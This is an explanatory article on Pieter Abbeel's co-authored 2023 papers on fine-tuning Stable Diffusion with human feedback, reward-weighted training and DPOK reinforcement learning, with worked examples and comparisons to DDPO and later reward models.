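# Pieter Abbeel's work on aligning text-to-image models with human feedback

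## The problem, the two papers and Abbeel's part in them

Text-to-image models are AI systems that produce an image from a written description, called a prompt. In 2023, two overlapping research teams trained one such model, Stable Diffusion, to follow prompts more closely. Both used a learned score that predicts whether people would approve of an image. Pieter Abbeel, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of California, Berkeley, co-authored both papers. In February, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion on a fixed collection of its own images, giving more weight to those with higher scores, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*. Three months later, in *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) had the model keep making new images during training and adjusted it according to their scores. The second paper was later presented at NeurIPS, a leading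 machine learning conference.

Both teams worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which made polished pictures but still got simple requests wrong. The prompt "A dog on the moon" could produce an astronaut, and "A green colored rabbit" could produce a rabbit on a green background. These are failures of image-text alignment, which is how well an image shows what its prompt asks for. Alignment is separate from fidelity, which is how natural and well made an image looks, regardless of its prompt.

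Lee and colleagues had people judge about 27,000 Stable Diffusion images, each made from a plain prompt that specified a number of objects, a colour, a background or a combination of these. The raters marked 61% of the counting images as bad, along with 60% of the combination images, 33% of the background images and 21% of the colour images. The team describes the data as class-balanced, so these shares are safer to use as a ranking of difficulty than as raw error rates. They still show clearly enough that the model's main weakness was counting. Lee and colleagues write that it "reliably" drew the right colours and backgrounds, which seems generous given that raters rejected a third of the background images.

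### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many small steps. To train such a model, researchers take a real image, shrink all its values slightly, add a little random noise, and repeat. If the noise added at each step has a variance of 0.02, each value keeps about 99% of its size per step and picks up noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. After 500 such steps, less than 1% of the original value is left, and the image is almost pure noise. In real systems, the amount of noise changes from step to step. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in these noisy versions.

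Generation runs this backwards. In the notation that Fan and colleagues use, the process starts at step T with a draw of pure noise, x_T, and ends at step 0 with the image, x_0. Each step in between is a random draw:

p(x_{t−1} | x_t, z) = N(μ(x_t, t, z), Σ_t)

Here z is the prompt and N is the normal distribution. From the current noisy version x_t, the network computes μ, its estimate of a slightly cleaner version, and the sampler draws the next version at random from near μ, with a spread Σ_t that is fixed in advance. Because every step involves chance, one prompt can produce many different images, some right and some wrong. In Stable Diffusion, the x's are compressed representations of an image, and a decoder turns the last one into pixels.

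At every step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. With a guidance weight of 3, it uses three times the prompted estimate minus twice the unprompted one. This pushes the image toward the prompt, but no part of the procedure checks whether the finished image matches it. Training rewards accurate estimates of the noise, and a model can make very accurate ones and still draw three wolves for a prompt that specifies four.

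### Reward models, human feedback and KL divergence

A person can tell at a glance whether an image shows "four wolves in the park", but it is hard to write a rule that checks this from the pixels. Training needs many thousands of these judgements, and some methods need them on images that do not exist yet, so asking people for every one is impractical. A reward model, trained on a set of human judgements, can supply the rest. It gives an image and its prompt a single number that stands in for human approval.

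Researchers had already developed a method for text, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate answers that a language model has written, and a reward model learns to predict their judgments. The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. By 2022 OpenAI had used the method to make its language model GPT-3 better at following instructions, and Lee and colleagues cite that success as their motivation for trying human feedback on images.

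The weak point is that a reward model is only an approximation of human judgement. If training pushes hard enough on the score, the score can go on rising while the images get worse, a failure called reward overoptimization. The usual restraint is to charge the model for moving away from its original self. That requires a measure of how far it has moved, and the standard one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the two models' probability distributions. For a new distribution P and an original Q it is

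KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i) / Q(i))

This quantity is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the original to produce a given output, averaged over the new model's outputs.

For example, a toy image model might draw a brown dog half the time and a black dog the other half. Training then shifts it to 90% brown and 10% black. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or 0.37. If training had changed nothing, both ratios would be 1, both logarithms 0, and the divergence 0. If training continues until 99% of the dogs are brown, the divergence rises to 0.64.

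The order of the two distributions matters. With the original first, the same two shifts come to 0.51 and 1.61, and the figure grows without limit as the black dogs disappear. So KL(original‖new) heavily penalizes a model that stops doing something the original did, while KL(new‖original) heavily penalizes one that starts doing something the original hardly ever did. Fan and colleagues use KL(new‖original) in their reinforcement learning and start from KL(original‖new) in the supervised training they ran for comparison.

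A KL penalty in either order applies to every departure from the original model, including ones the researchers want, such as learning to draw four wolves every time. How well it restrains the model therefore depends on how the researchers weigh it against the reward.

### The shared pipeline and the main difference

Both papers rest on the same three steps:

1. People rate images that a text-to-image model has made.
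2. A reward model learns to predict those ratings from the image and the prompt.
3. Researchers train the text-to-image model so that its images score higher.

Lee and colleagues carried out all three themselves. Fan and colleagues made their contribution in the third. They skipped the first two by using ImageReward, an openly released reward model that another group had trained on a large set of human judgements.

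The papers differ mainly in which images the third step uses. In the first paper, the original Stable Diffusion makes all the images once, before fine-tuning begins. The reward model scores them, and the text-to-image model then learns to imitate them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. In the second paper, the model makes a batch of images, ImageReward scores them, the model changes a little, and the changed model makes the next batch. When Fan and colleagues compared the two approaches, they gave each the same number of images, 20,000.

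A hypothetical example shows why the timing could matter. Suppose the original model gets "four wolves" right in one image out of ten. A fixed set of 1,000 images then holds about 100 good examples, however much the model improves. With fresh images, a model that has improved to three in ten produces about 300 good examples in its next 1,000. It can also move gradually toward pictures the original would almost never have drawn, whereas training on a fixed set can only favour the best of what the original already made. Fresh images don't help a model that never comes close, because the first batches still come from the original and would contain nothing to reward.

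As the text-to-image model changes during training, the reward model has to score fresh images that are less and less like the ones people rated. Fan and colleagues count this as an advantage, because training then benefits from the reward model's ability to generalise. But the reward model's errors are also likely to be worst on these images, which makes the KL penalty more important in the second paper than it would be with a fixed set of images.

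Lee and colleagues had already written that reinforcement learning might well produce better models, because it makes new samples during training and a KL penalty can limit overfitting to the reward. They put it off because it usually takes a lot of tuning and engineering. *DPOK* (Diffusion Policy Optimization with KL regularization) is largely the follow-up they described, and eight of its ten authors had worked on the first paper.

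### Abbeel's part

Abbeel is the seventh author on both papers. The first has nine authors, five at Google Research and four at Berkeley, and lists Kimin Lee, then at Google, as the corresponding author. The second lists Ying Fan and Kimin Lee as equal technical contributors.

| Author | Lee and colleagues, February 2023 | Fan and colleagues, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimin Lee | Google Research; correspondence | KAIST (work done at Google Research); equal technical contributor |
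| Ying Fan | – | Google Research and University of Wisconsin-Madison; equal technical contributor |
| Hao Liu | UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley |
| Olivia Watkins | UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley |
| Yuqing Du | UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley |
| Pieter Abbeel | UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley |
| Moonkyung Ryu | Google Research | Google Research |
| Craig Boutilier | Google Research | Google Research |
| Mohammad Ghavamzadeh | Google Research | Amazon (work done at Google Research) |
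| Shixiang Shane Gu | Google Research | – |
| Kangwook Lee | – | University of Wisconsin-Madison |

Neither paper divides the credit any further, so no particular idea or experiment can be attributed to Abbeel. Kimin Lee, who has a leading role in both, has the strongest claim to individual credit. According to the second paper's acknowledgements, Watkins and Du were funded by the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research centre at Berkeley that works on AI safety.

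Abbeel's earlier research is easier to trace, because the two papers cite four works that he co-authored. Fan and colleagues take their notation and their whole formulation of step-by-step denoising from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), by Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Abbeel. They also cite the paper on generalized advantage estimation (2015), by John Schulman, Abbeel and three others, for a way to make reinforcement learning updates less noisy by subtracting the expected reward from the reward received. *PEBBLE* (2021), by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Abbeel, used human feedback to train reinforcement learning agents without a hand-designed reward. *Chain of Hindsight* (2023), by Hao Liu, Carmelo Sferrazza and Abbeel, used feedback to align language models.

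DPOK uses techniques from the 2020 and 2015 papers. The other two appear only in lists of related research, but they show that Abbeel had worked on human feedback with Kimin Lee and with Hao Liu before the three of them applied it to images.

Abbeel has since joined Amazon while keeping his Berkeley professorship. He moved there in 2024, when the company licensed the technology of Covariant, a robotics startup he had co-founded, and hired its team. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's chief executive put him in charge of frontier model research in December 2025. Amazon describes this group as the team that builds its base model. According to GeekWire, he still led that work when Amazon closed a separate AI lab in San Francisco in 2026. On December 1 the research group released Ergo, which Amazon (2026) describes as an open-weights model for software engineering and other agent work.

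## Learning from human ratings: the reward model and reward-weighted training

### The ratings

Lee and colleagues built about 2,700 prompts from 25 objects, nine colours, the numbers one to six, and eight backgrounds such as a forest, a desert and the moon. The prompts ranged from "A red colored dog" to "Five white dogs in the city". Stable Diffusion made either 60 or 6 images for each prompt, depending on the prompt's category, for a total of 27,528 images. More than half of these came from prompts in the combination category.

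Two people labelled the images. They saw three at a time, all from the same prompt, and marked each one good or bad for image-text alignment, or skipped it if it was hard to judge. They rated 70.4% of the colour images good, but only 34.4% of the counting images. They skipped 5% of images overall. The skip rate was highest for colour (8.8%), presumably because people can disagree about whether, for example, a dog is green enough to match the prompt.

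Good-or-bad labels carry little information. They don't show which of two good images is better, and the labels used here almost entirely left out fidelity. The team chose this format because the prompts were simple enough to make the criterion fairly clear. They expected rankings to be more useful for artistic or open-ended prompts and named ranking data as a direction for later work.

### The reward model

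The reward model starts from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training made the embeddings of an image and its caption more similar, and those of mismatched images and captions less similar. The similarity between the two embeddings, known as the CLIP score, therefore roughly measures how well a text fits an image.

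Lee and colleagues joined the two embeddings end to end and fed them into a small network, which outputs a reward r(x, z) between 0 and 1 for image x and prompt z. They trained this network on 23,000 of the labelled images and kept the rest for validation. The first part of its training loss is the ordinary squared error:

L_MSE = E[(y − r(x, z))²]

Here y is 1 for a good image and 0 for a bad one, and E is the average over the labelled images. A good image with a reward of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the loss, and one with a reward of 0.2 adds 0.64. This loss alone is lowest when the reward for a given kind of image equals the share of such images that people marked good. A reward of 0.7 then means roughly a 70% chance of approval.

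The second part, prompt classification, gets more out of each label. For every image that people marked good, a simple rule writes several altered prompts, such as "Green dog" for a picture of a red dog. The reward model has to pick out the original. Its rewards for the different prompts become probabilities through this formula:

P(i) = exp(r(x, z_i)/T) / Σ_j exp(r(x, z_j)/T)

The loss L_pc is −ln P for the true prompt, averaged over the good images. The team set the temperature T to 2. Suppose the true prompt gets a reward of 0.9 and two altered ones get 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing by 2 gives 0.45, 0.1 and 0.05, and the exponentials of these are 1.57, 1.11 and 1.05. The true prompt's probability is 1.57/3.72, or 0.42, and the loss is 0.87. A model that couldn't tell the prompts apart would give each a probability of one third, for a loss of 1.10.

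The probability is only 0.42 despite the clear separation because rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Even perfect rewards of 1, 0 and 0 would give only 0.45 at this temperature. With a temperature of 0.1, the original three rewards would give 0.999, leaving almost nothing for training to correct. The higher temperature mildly pushes the model to separate the prompts further.

The full loss adds the two parts, with a weight λ of 0.5 on the second:

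L_reward = L_MSE + λ · L_pc

With squared error alone, the network could do fairly well by learning which images tend to be rated "good", whatever the prompt. Prompt classification prevents this because the image is the same for every candidate prompt. Anything that raises all the rewards equally cancels out of the formula, so only the match between image and prompt counts. The method also needs no extra labelling.

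To test the reward model, the team checked how often it gave the higher reward to the image people preferred in a pair generated from the same prompt. It was right about 80% of the time on unseen prompts, compared with 50% for guessing, and it beat the CLIP score on both seen and unseen prompts. Accuracy fell when the team left out prompt classification or halved the number of images per prompt.

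The team held back five objects (bear, tiger, rabbit, rose and wolf) and combined them with the same kinds of colour, number and background as before, so the "unseen" prompts were new only in their objects. The 80% shows that the reward model can apply what it learned about "four" or "green" to new objects, but not how well it handles other kinds of prompt, such as those asking for one object on top of another.

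### Reward-weighted training

With the reward model fixed, Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to minimise

L(θ) = E_model[−r(x, z) · log p_θ(x|z)] + β · E_pre[−log p_θ(x|z)]

where p_θ(x|z) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, produces image x from prompt z. The first average runs over the original model's own images, and r sets how much each one counts.

Take four images for "four wolves in the park", with made-up rewards:

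| Image | Reward | Share of the total weight | Share without rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wolves | 0.9 | 47% | 25% |
| Four wolves, one half hidden | 0.6 | 32% | 25% |
| Three wolves | 0.3 | 16% | 25% |
| One dog | 0.1 | 5% | 25% |

The best image gets nine times as much weight as the worst. But because no image gets a negative weight, the model still learns to imitate the worst one a little.

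This matters most where the original model is weakest. Suppose it gets a prompt right one time in ten, and the reward model gives 0.9 to correct images and 0.1 to wrong ones. In every ten images, the one correct image has a weight of 0.9, and the nine wrong ones have a combined weight of 0.9. A model that fitted the weighted set perfectly would be right half the time, five times as often as the original.

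The second average is the pre-training term, and β sets its strength. It keeps the model learning from 625,000 ordinary captioned pictures from the public LAION-5B collection. The team added it because the generated images are not very diverse and the model can overfit to them.

Computing log p_θ(x|z) for a finished image is impractical with a diffusion model. Fan and colleagues, who use nearly the same loss for their supervised comparison, replace it with a bound, the squared error of the model's denoising estimate, and multiply this by the image's reward. Reward-weighted training can therefore be implemented as ordinary diffusion training with one extra factor per image, which is a large part of its appeal.

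Lee and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate another 16,000 unlabelled images and scored them with the reward model. They kept Stable Diffusion's text encoder fixed and tuned only the part that removes noise, for 10,000 updates on four GPUs. Each update used 256 generated images and 256 ordinary ones, so the model went through the generated set about 60 times.

### What the raters preferred

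For the evaluation, the team wrote 120 prompts, half with objects from the training data and half with the five held-out objects. Raters saw two anonymous sets of four images, one from the tuned model and one from the original, and chose the better set or declared a tie. They judged image-text alignment and fidelity separately, and nine raters answered each query.

On image-text alignment, the tuned model got at least seven of the nine votes in half the queries. Among prompts with familiar objects, its lead was largest on counting, where raters preferred it 69% of the time and the original 12%. The figures were 59% to 10% for colour and 53% to 14% for backgrounds. So the method helped most where Stable Diffusion had been weakest. The team notes, though, that the tuned model still sometimes drew the wrong number of wolves.

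Fidelity got slightly worse. The original model received at least seven votes in 15% of queries, and the tuned one in 10%. The individual votes are less clear. On prompts with familiar objects, they leaned towards the tuned model in all three categories but varied very widely. Raters seem to have found it much harder to agree on fidelity than on whether a picture showed three dogs.

These prompts all follow the same templates as the training data. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried reward-weighted training on prompts from real users, using their own reward model to set the weights. The tuned model did worse than the original, winning only 39.5% of comparisons in human rankings. They attribute this to the weights, which stay between 0 and 1 and so let bad images keep some influence. On difficult prompts, even the best images in the set may be poor.

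The arithmetic above supports that explanation, but the test was hard for the method. Xu and colleagues gave every method they compared the same settings and a single pass through 20,000 images, far less training than in the original experiment. They were also presenting their own rival method, which sends the reward's gradient directly back into the image model and won 58.8% of its comparisons. Their result is good evidence that reward-weighted training does not transfer easily to real prompts, but weaker evidence that it can't work on them.

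### Selecting images instead of training

A reward model can also improve images without training the image model. In rejection sampling, the untuned model makes several images, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the best. Lee and colleagues made 16 images per prompt, kept the four with the highest rewards, and had raters compare these with four random ones. The selected images won at least seven of nine votes on image-text alignment in 46% of queries, with no loss of fidelity. Images from the tuned model did so in 50% of queries against the same baseline.

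The team then compared the two approaches directly:

| At least seven of nine votes | Tuned model | Original model, best 4 of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text alignment | 20% of queries | 10% of queries |
| Fidelity | 3% of queries | 20% of queries |

In most queries, neither fine-tuning nor selecting images with the reward model had a clear majority. Fine-tuning led on following the prompt but trailed by a wider margin on image quality. This is awkward for a paper about fine-tuning, since it suggests that most of the benefit came from the reward model and that selecting images could capture much of it. Lee and colleagues expected more human data and better tuning to reduce the loss of fidelity.

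Fine-tuning still has a practical advantage because the training is done only once, while selection at this rate requires generating four times as many images every time someone uses the model. Selection also depends on the original model getting the prompt right reasonably often. If it succeeds one time in three, a batch of 16 will contain at least four correct images about 83% of the time. If it succeeds one time in ten, that falls to about 7%, and in the remaining batches even a perfect reward model would have to include wrong images in its selection. The two methods can be combined by selecting among the tuned model's images.

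### ImageReward and the move to rankings

Xu and colleagues collected the kind of data that the first paper had called for. They took 8,878 prompts from real users, each with four to nine images, and had trained annotators rate the images and then rank them from best to worst. The rankings broke down into 136,892 pairs. For a pair in which people preferred image x_i to image x_j, the loss is

−log σ(r(x_i, z) − r(x_j, z))

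where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If the preferred image scores one point higher, the model is in effect giving a 73% chance that people would prefer it. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so ImageReward has no fixed scale from 0 to 1, and its scores can be negative.

It also measures something broader, because the annotators considered image-text alignment, fidelity and harmlessness together. A high score can therefore mean that an image matches its prompt, that it looks good, or some mixture of the two.

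Before using ImageReward in *DPOK*, Fan and colleagues checked how often it gave the higher score to the image that people had rated better. They compared it with the CLIP score and with the score from BLIP, the image-and-text model on which ImageReward is built:

| Type of prompt | CLIP | BLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 82% | 77% | 86% |
| Count | 66% | 62% | 74% |
| Location | 81% | 78% | 80% |
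| Composition | 71% | 71% | 80% |
| Complex, from real users | 55% | 58% | 65% |

ImageReward was the best choice overall, though CLIP was marginally better on location. ImageReward's weakest result on the simple prompts was on counting, where it got about one pair in four wrong. This weakness matters because counting was also where Stable Diffusion most needed to improve.

Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on only about 65% of pairs, so no single score could match all of the annotators' choices. ImageReward's 65% accuracy on complex prompts means it predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would.

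### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Later groups mostly kept the pairwise loss, or a variant of it, and used more data and larger underlying models. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) came with nearly six times as many comparisons as ImageReward. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP and BLIP with a vision-language model, a large language model that also takes images as input. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used votes from Arena, a site where people compare images from anonymous models.

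| Reward model | Human judgements | Form | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 27,528 | Good, bad or skip | CLIP |
| Xu and colleagues | 136,892 pairs | Rankings of 4 to 9 images | BLIP |
| *Human Preference Score v2* | 798,000 | Better of two | CLIP |
| Ma and colleagues | 1.17 million | Better of two | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters |
| Ban and colleagues | About 5 million | Votes between two | Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters |

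The newer models are better on newer images. On the test set that Ma and colleagues built, which includes pictures from recent generators, HPSv3 picked the preferred image 76.9% of the time and ImageReward 58.6%. HPSv3 had an advantage there because its training data came from the same collection. Much of the improvement also came from its larger underlying model, since accuracy dropped to 63.5% when CLIP was used instead. On ImageReward's own test set, HPSv3 scored 66.8%, less than two points above ImageReward, which would be expected if disagreement between people limits how accurate a model can be.

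*DiT-Reward* (2026) instead builds the reward model from the image generator itself, on the reasoning that a model that can generate an image from a prompt must already represent how the two are related.

More preference data has not fixed reward models' trouble with counting, however. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave reward models an image with a right and a wrong description and checked which description scored higher. ImageReward was right 56% of the time on one counting test and 52% on two tests of spatial relations, where guessing gives 50%. It was right 84% to 96% of the time when the wrong description added, replaced or swapped an object or attribute.

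HPSv3 did better on counting and spatial relations but still scored only 63% on the same counting test. It also did worse on most of the tests than Qwen2.5-VL, the untuned vision-language model that Su and colleagues used for comparison. HPSv3 is based on the earlier Qwen2-VL, according to its paper, so some of the gap may be due to the difference between versions. In a cleaner experiment, Su and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on ImageReward's data, and it too lost much of its ability to judge what an image shows.

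Their explanation is that two images from the same prompt usually differ in both correctness and attractiveness, so a reward model can predict people's choices fairly well from looks alone. They therefore add training pairs with the same image and two different prompts, for instance with the count off by one. Like the very similar prompt classification of February 2023, this works because the image's looks cancel out. With such pairs making up about a quarter of the training data, their model nearly matched HPSv3 at predicting preferences and was much better at judging content. On a benchmark of prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, using their model to pick the best of 50 images from a fast generator gave 64.5% correct, against 62.4% with the next-best reward model.

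Ban and colleagues address the same weakness by combining their preference model with a second reward based on checklists. A language model turns each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions, a vision-language model answers them for each image, and the reward is the share of yes answers. They trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev with different rewards and had another AI model compare the results with the original's. The version trained on preferences alone won 50.7% of comparisons, barely more than half, and the version trained on the checklist alone won 36.6%. Using both rewards raised the win rate to 58.9%. Adding a second checklist that checked for unwanted additions, used only where the prompt called for strict adherence, raised it to 64.2%. People voting blind on Arena also favoured this last version over the original.

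They also measured the effect of the quantity of human data. With the rest of the recipe unchanged, a preference model trained on 10,000 pairs gave a win rate of 53.7%, one trained on 100,000 gave 60.7%, and one trained on the full set of more than 5 million gave 64.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. But the returns clearly diminish, since going from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs raised the win rate twice as much as going from 100,000 to the full set.

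## DPOK: reinforcement learning on the denoising steps

Reward-weighted training had improved image-text alignment at some cost to fidelity. In their NeurIPS slides, Fan and colleagues suggest two causes. The original model's images may not be varied or good enough to learn from, and training on them can push the model too far from where it started. They addressed the first with online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps making new images and learns from their scores, and the second with a KL penalty.

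Because reward-weighted training can only imitate what the original model already makes, Fan and colleagues expected online training to reach higher rewards.

### Denoising as a decision process

Reinforcement learning trains a system that makes a series of choices and receives rewards for them. Fan and colleagues treat each denoising step as one choice:

| Term | General meaning | In DPOK |
|---|---|---|
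| State | The situation before a choice | The prompt z and the current noisy version x_t |
| Action | The choice | The next, slightly cleaner version x_{t−1} |
| Policy | The probability of each choice | p_θ(x_{t−1} \| x_t, z), the model's own random draw |
| Reward | The score for the choices | r(x_0, z) after the last step, 0 before it |

The policy here is the diffusion model itself, so improving the policy means fine-tuning the model. The aim is to raise the average reward of the finished images, and the gradient of that average is

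∇_θ E[r(x_0, z)] = E[r(x_0, z) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, z)]

E averages over images that the current model makes. For each step, ∇_θ log p_θ is the change to the parameters that would make the same draw more likely. The formula multiplies this change by the final reward, so every draw that led to a high-scoring image becomes more likely. If the reward is negative, as ImageReward's scores can be, the draws become less likely.

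Differentiating the reward back through the whole chain of denoising steps would be more direct, but Fan and colleagues rejected this because it uses a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. With the policy gradient, the noisy versions are treated as recorded data, so training can handle each step separately. The reward enters only as a number, so the reward model doesn't need to be differentiable. However, one number for the whole image doesn't show which steps helped, which makes the gradient noisy.

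The formula also uses exact log-probabilities, because each step is a draw from a normal distribution with a known mean and spread. Reward-weighted training requires the log-probability of the finished image, for which it can only use a bound.

Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee, who co-wrote DPOK, had already applied policy gradients to diffusion models in a January 2023 paper. They wanted to generate realistic images in fewer steps, and their reward came from a network trained to tell generated images from real ones. DPOK's gradient formula is a modified version of a theorem from that paper, which Abbeel did not co-author.

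### One step, with and without a baseline

For example, the network might predict a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for a single value in the image. The sampler draws 0.5, and the finished image gets a reward of 1.2. For a normal distribution, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (x − μ)/σ², which here is 0.5. Multiplying this by the reward gives 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises the mean from 0 to 0.06, towards the value that was drawn.

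But 1.2 may not be a good score for this prompt. If the model's images usually get 1.5, this one was worse than average, and the update made it more likely. Subtracting a baseline of 1.5 changes the update to (1.2 − 1.5) × 0.5 = −0.15, which moves the mean to −0.015, away from the value drawn.

A baseline removes noise from the updates without changing their average, because draws above and below the mean cancel out. Suppose every image got a reward of exactly 1.5, so there was nothing to learn. Without a baseline, the updates to this value would still scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5, but with the baseline they would all be zero.

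Fan and colleagues use a learned value function, V(x_t, z), as their baseline. It predicts the final reward from a partly denoised image and its prompt, and they train it to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual rewards. They then weight each denoising step by the difference between the final reward and the reward predicted just before that step. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", the value function raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51, and the aesthetic score rose slightly, from 5.57 to 5.60. The team found similar improvements when training on many prompts.

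### How the team ran it

Fan and colleagues kept Stable Diffusion's original weights fixed and applied low-rank adaptation (LoRA) only to the network that removes noise. LoRA adds a trainable correction to a large weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so a rank-4 correction to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

In each round, the model made 10 images, ImageReward scored them, and the team updated the model five times. Over 2,000 rounds, this came to 20,000 images and 10,000 updates.

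DPOK uses the same images five times, so after the first update they come from a slightly outdated model. To correct for this, it multiplies each step's term by a ratio, the probability of the draw under the current model divided by its probability under the model that made it. It also clips the ratio, so a step stops contributing to the update once its ratio leaves the range from 0.9999 to 1.0001. This keeps the model from changing much before it makes new images.

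### Four prompts, four models

For the main experiment, the team trained a separate model on each of four prompts, which tested colour ("A green colored rabbit"), counting ("Four wolves in the park"), location ("A dog on the moon") and combining objects ("A cat and a dog"). For comparison, they trained four supervised models with a reward-weighted loss, each on 20,000 images from the original Stable Diffusion. The team used a form of KL penalty in training both sets.

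Both methods raised the ImageReward score on all four prompts, and reinforcement learning raised it more. The team also scored the images with an aesthetic predictor, a separate model that estimates how attractive people would find an image. The supervised models scored lower on it than the reinforcement learning models, and sometimes lower than the original model. Many of the supervised models' images had oversaturated colours.

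Eight people then compared the two methods. In each comparison, they saw four images from each model and judged image-text alignment and image quality separately. Each model generated 40 images for each of four prompts, so each rater made 40 comparisons. On average, the raters preferred the reinforcement learning models on both counts. This is the paper's best evidence that the higher scores reflect differences people can see, but it covers only those four prompts, and the raters did not compare either method with the original model.

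In another single-prompt test, Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey when given "Four roses", because Four Roses is also a bourbon brand and the model had learned from images on the web. ImageReward gave these pictures low scores. After training, Stable Diffusion drew flowers, and its average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

### Training on many prompts

The team also trained one model on 104 captions from MS-CoCo, a collection of everyday photographs, and another on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set written to test image generators. They used the value function, a weaker KL penalty and 50,000 images per model.

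| Training prompts | ImageReward, original | ImageReward, tuned | Aesthetic score, original | Aesthetic score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 from MS-CoCo | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| 183 from DrawBench | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

These gains are much smaller than the one on "Four roses". Under the formula behind ImageReward, a gain of 0.33 means roughly a 58% predicted chance that a person would prefer the tuned model's image, and a gain of 0.45 means about 61%, compared with 84% for "Four roses". One likely reason is that the model trained on far fewer images per prompt, about 270 (50,000 images spread over 183 prompts) compared with 20,000 in the single-prompt runs. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that training on many prompts takes longer and needs more tuning.

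The model was trained to raise its ImageReward score on the same prompts used to evaluate it. The higher score shows that the optimisation worked, but any mistakes ImageReward makes also affect the result. The steady aesthetic score is a useful check on how the images look, but it is weak evidence of whether they match their prompts, and there was no human evaluation of these models.

Some later papers report more independent measures. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on HPSv3 that improved on all five other metrics tested, including ImageReward, which rose from −0.54 to −0.18.

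### DDPO, the concurrent paper

Also in May 2023, Black, Janner and colleagues introduced a very similar method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. The two teams worked independently but used the same decision process and the same basic gradient. They also chose the same clipping range, which Black and colleagues note is very small for reinforcement learning.

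DDPO has no KL penalty and no learned value function. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, subtracts the mean from each new reward and divides by the standard deviation. The mean serves as a baseline, but it is cruder than DPOK's because it is the same for every denoising step.

Black and colleagues describe the method of Lee and colleagues as a single round of reward-weighted regression. In the general form, the model generates a set of images, trains on them with weights based on reward, and repeats the process with new images. In Black and colleagues' tests, DDPO did clearly better than this repeated version on all three rewards: small file size, large file size and aesthetic score.

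DDPO also had fresher data, since it made 256 images per round and the regression made 10,000. To separate the effect of fresher data from that of the training objective, Black and colleagues varied how often the regression made new images. More frequent rounds helped up to a point and then hurt, and no setting matched DDPO. The DPOK experiments had not separated these effects, because their reinforcement learning and supervised models differed in both data and training objective. The DDPO result suggests that fresh images help but the policy gradient matters too, at least for rewards based on file size and looks.

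Black and colleagues object that DPOK mainly trains a different model for each prompt, whereas they train on up to 398 prompts at once. This is true of DPOK's main experiments but omits the results on 104 and 183 prompts. The 398 prompts were only animal names, used for the file-size rewards. To improve image-text alignment, they trained on 135 combinations of 45 animals and three activities, which are much less varied than DrawBench. Their point about generalisation is stronger, because they measured how DDPO's aesthetic training carried over to unseen animals and everyday objects, while Fan and colleagues only showed sample images for a few new prompts.

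The DDPO paper also compares its method directly with DPOK. Black and colleagues trained a single model on essentially the same four prompts as DPOK, with the same base model, LoRA and ImageReward. After 20,000 scored images in total, it outperformed DPOK's four separate models, which had used 20,000 images each.

This is an impressive result for DDPO, but it doesn't show which part of the method produced it. Black and colleagues took DPOK's scores from the paper instead of rerunning it, and they used their own settings, including a learning rate 30 times higher. They also left out the KL penalty, and by 25,000 images the aesthetic score for the wolves had started to fall.

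### From Flow-GRPO to the methods of 2026

Many newer image generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a path from noise to image. The starting noise determines the whole path, so there are no further random choices for a policy gradient to make more or less likely. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding noise at each step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images. It also cut the number of denoising steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster.

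For the baseline, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method borrowed from language models. The model generates a group of images for the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. This replaces a value function, which would have to be trained.

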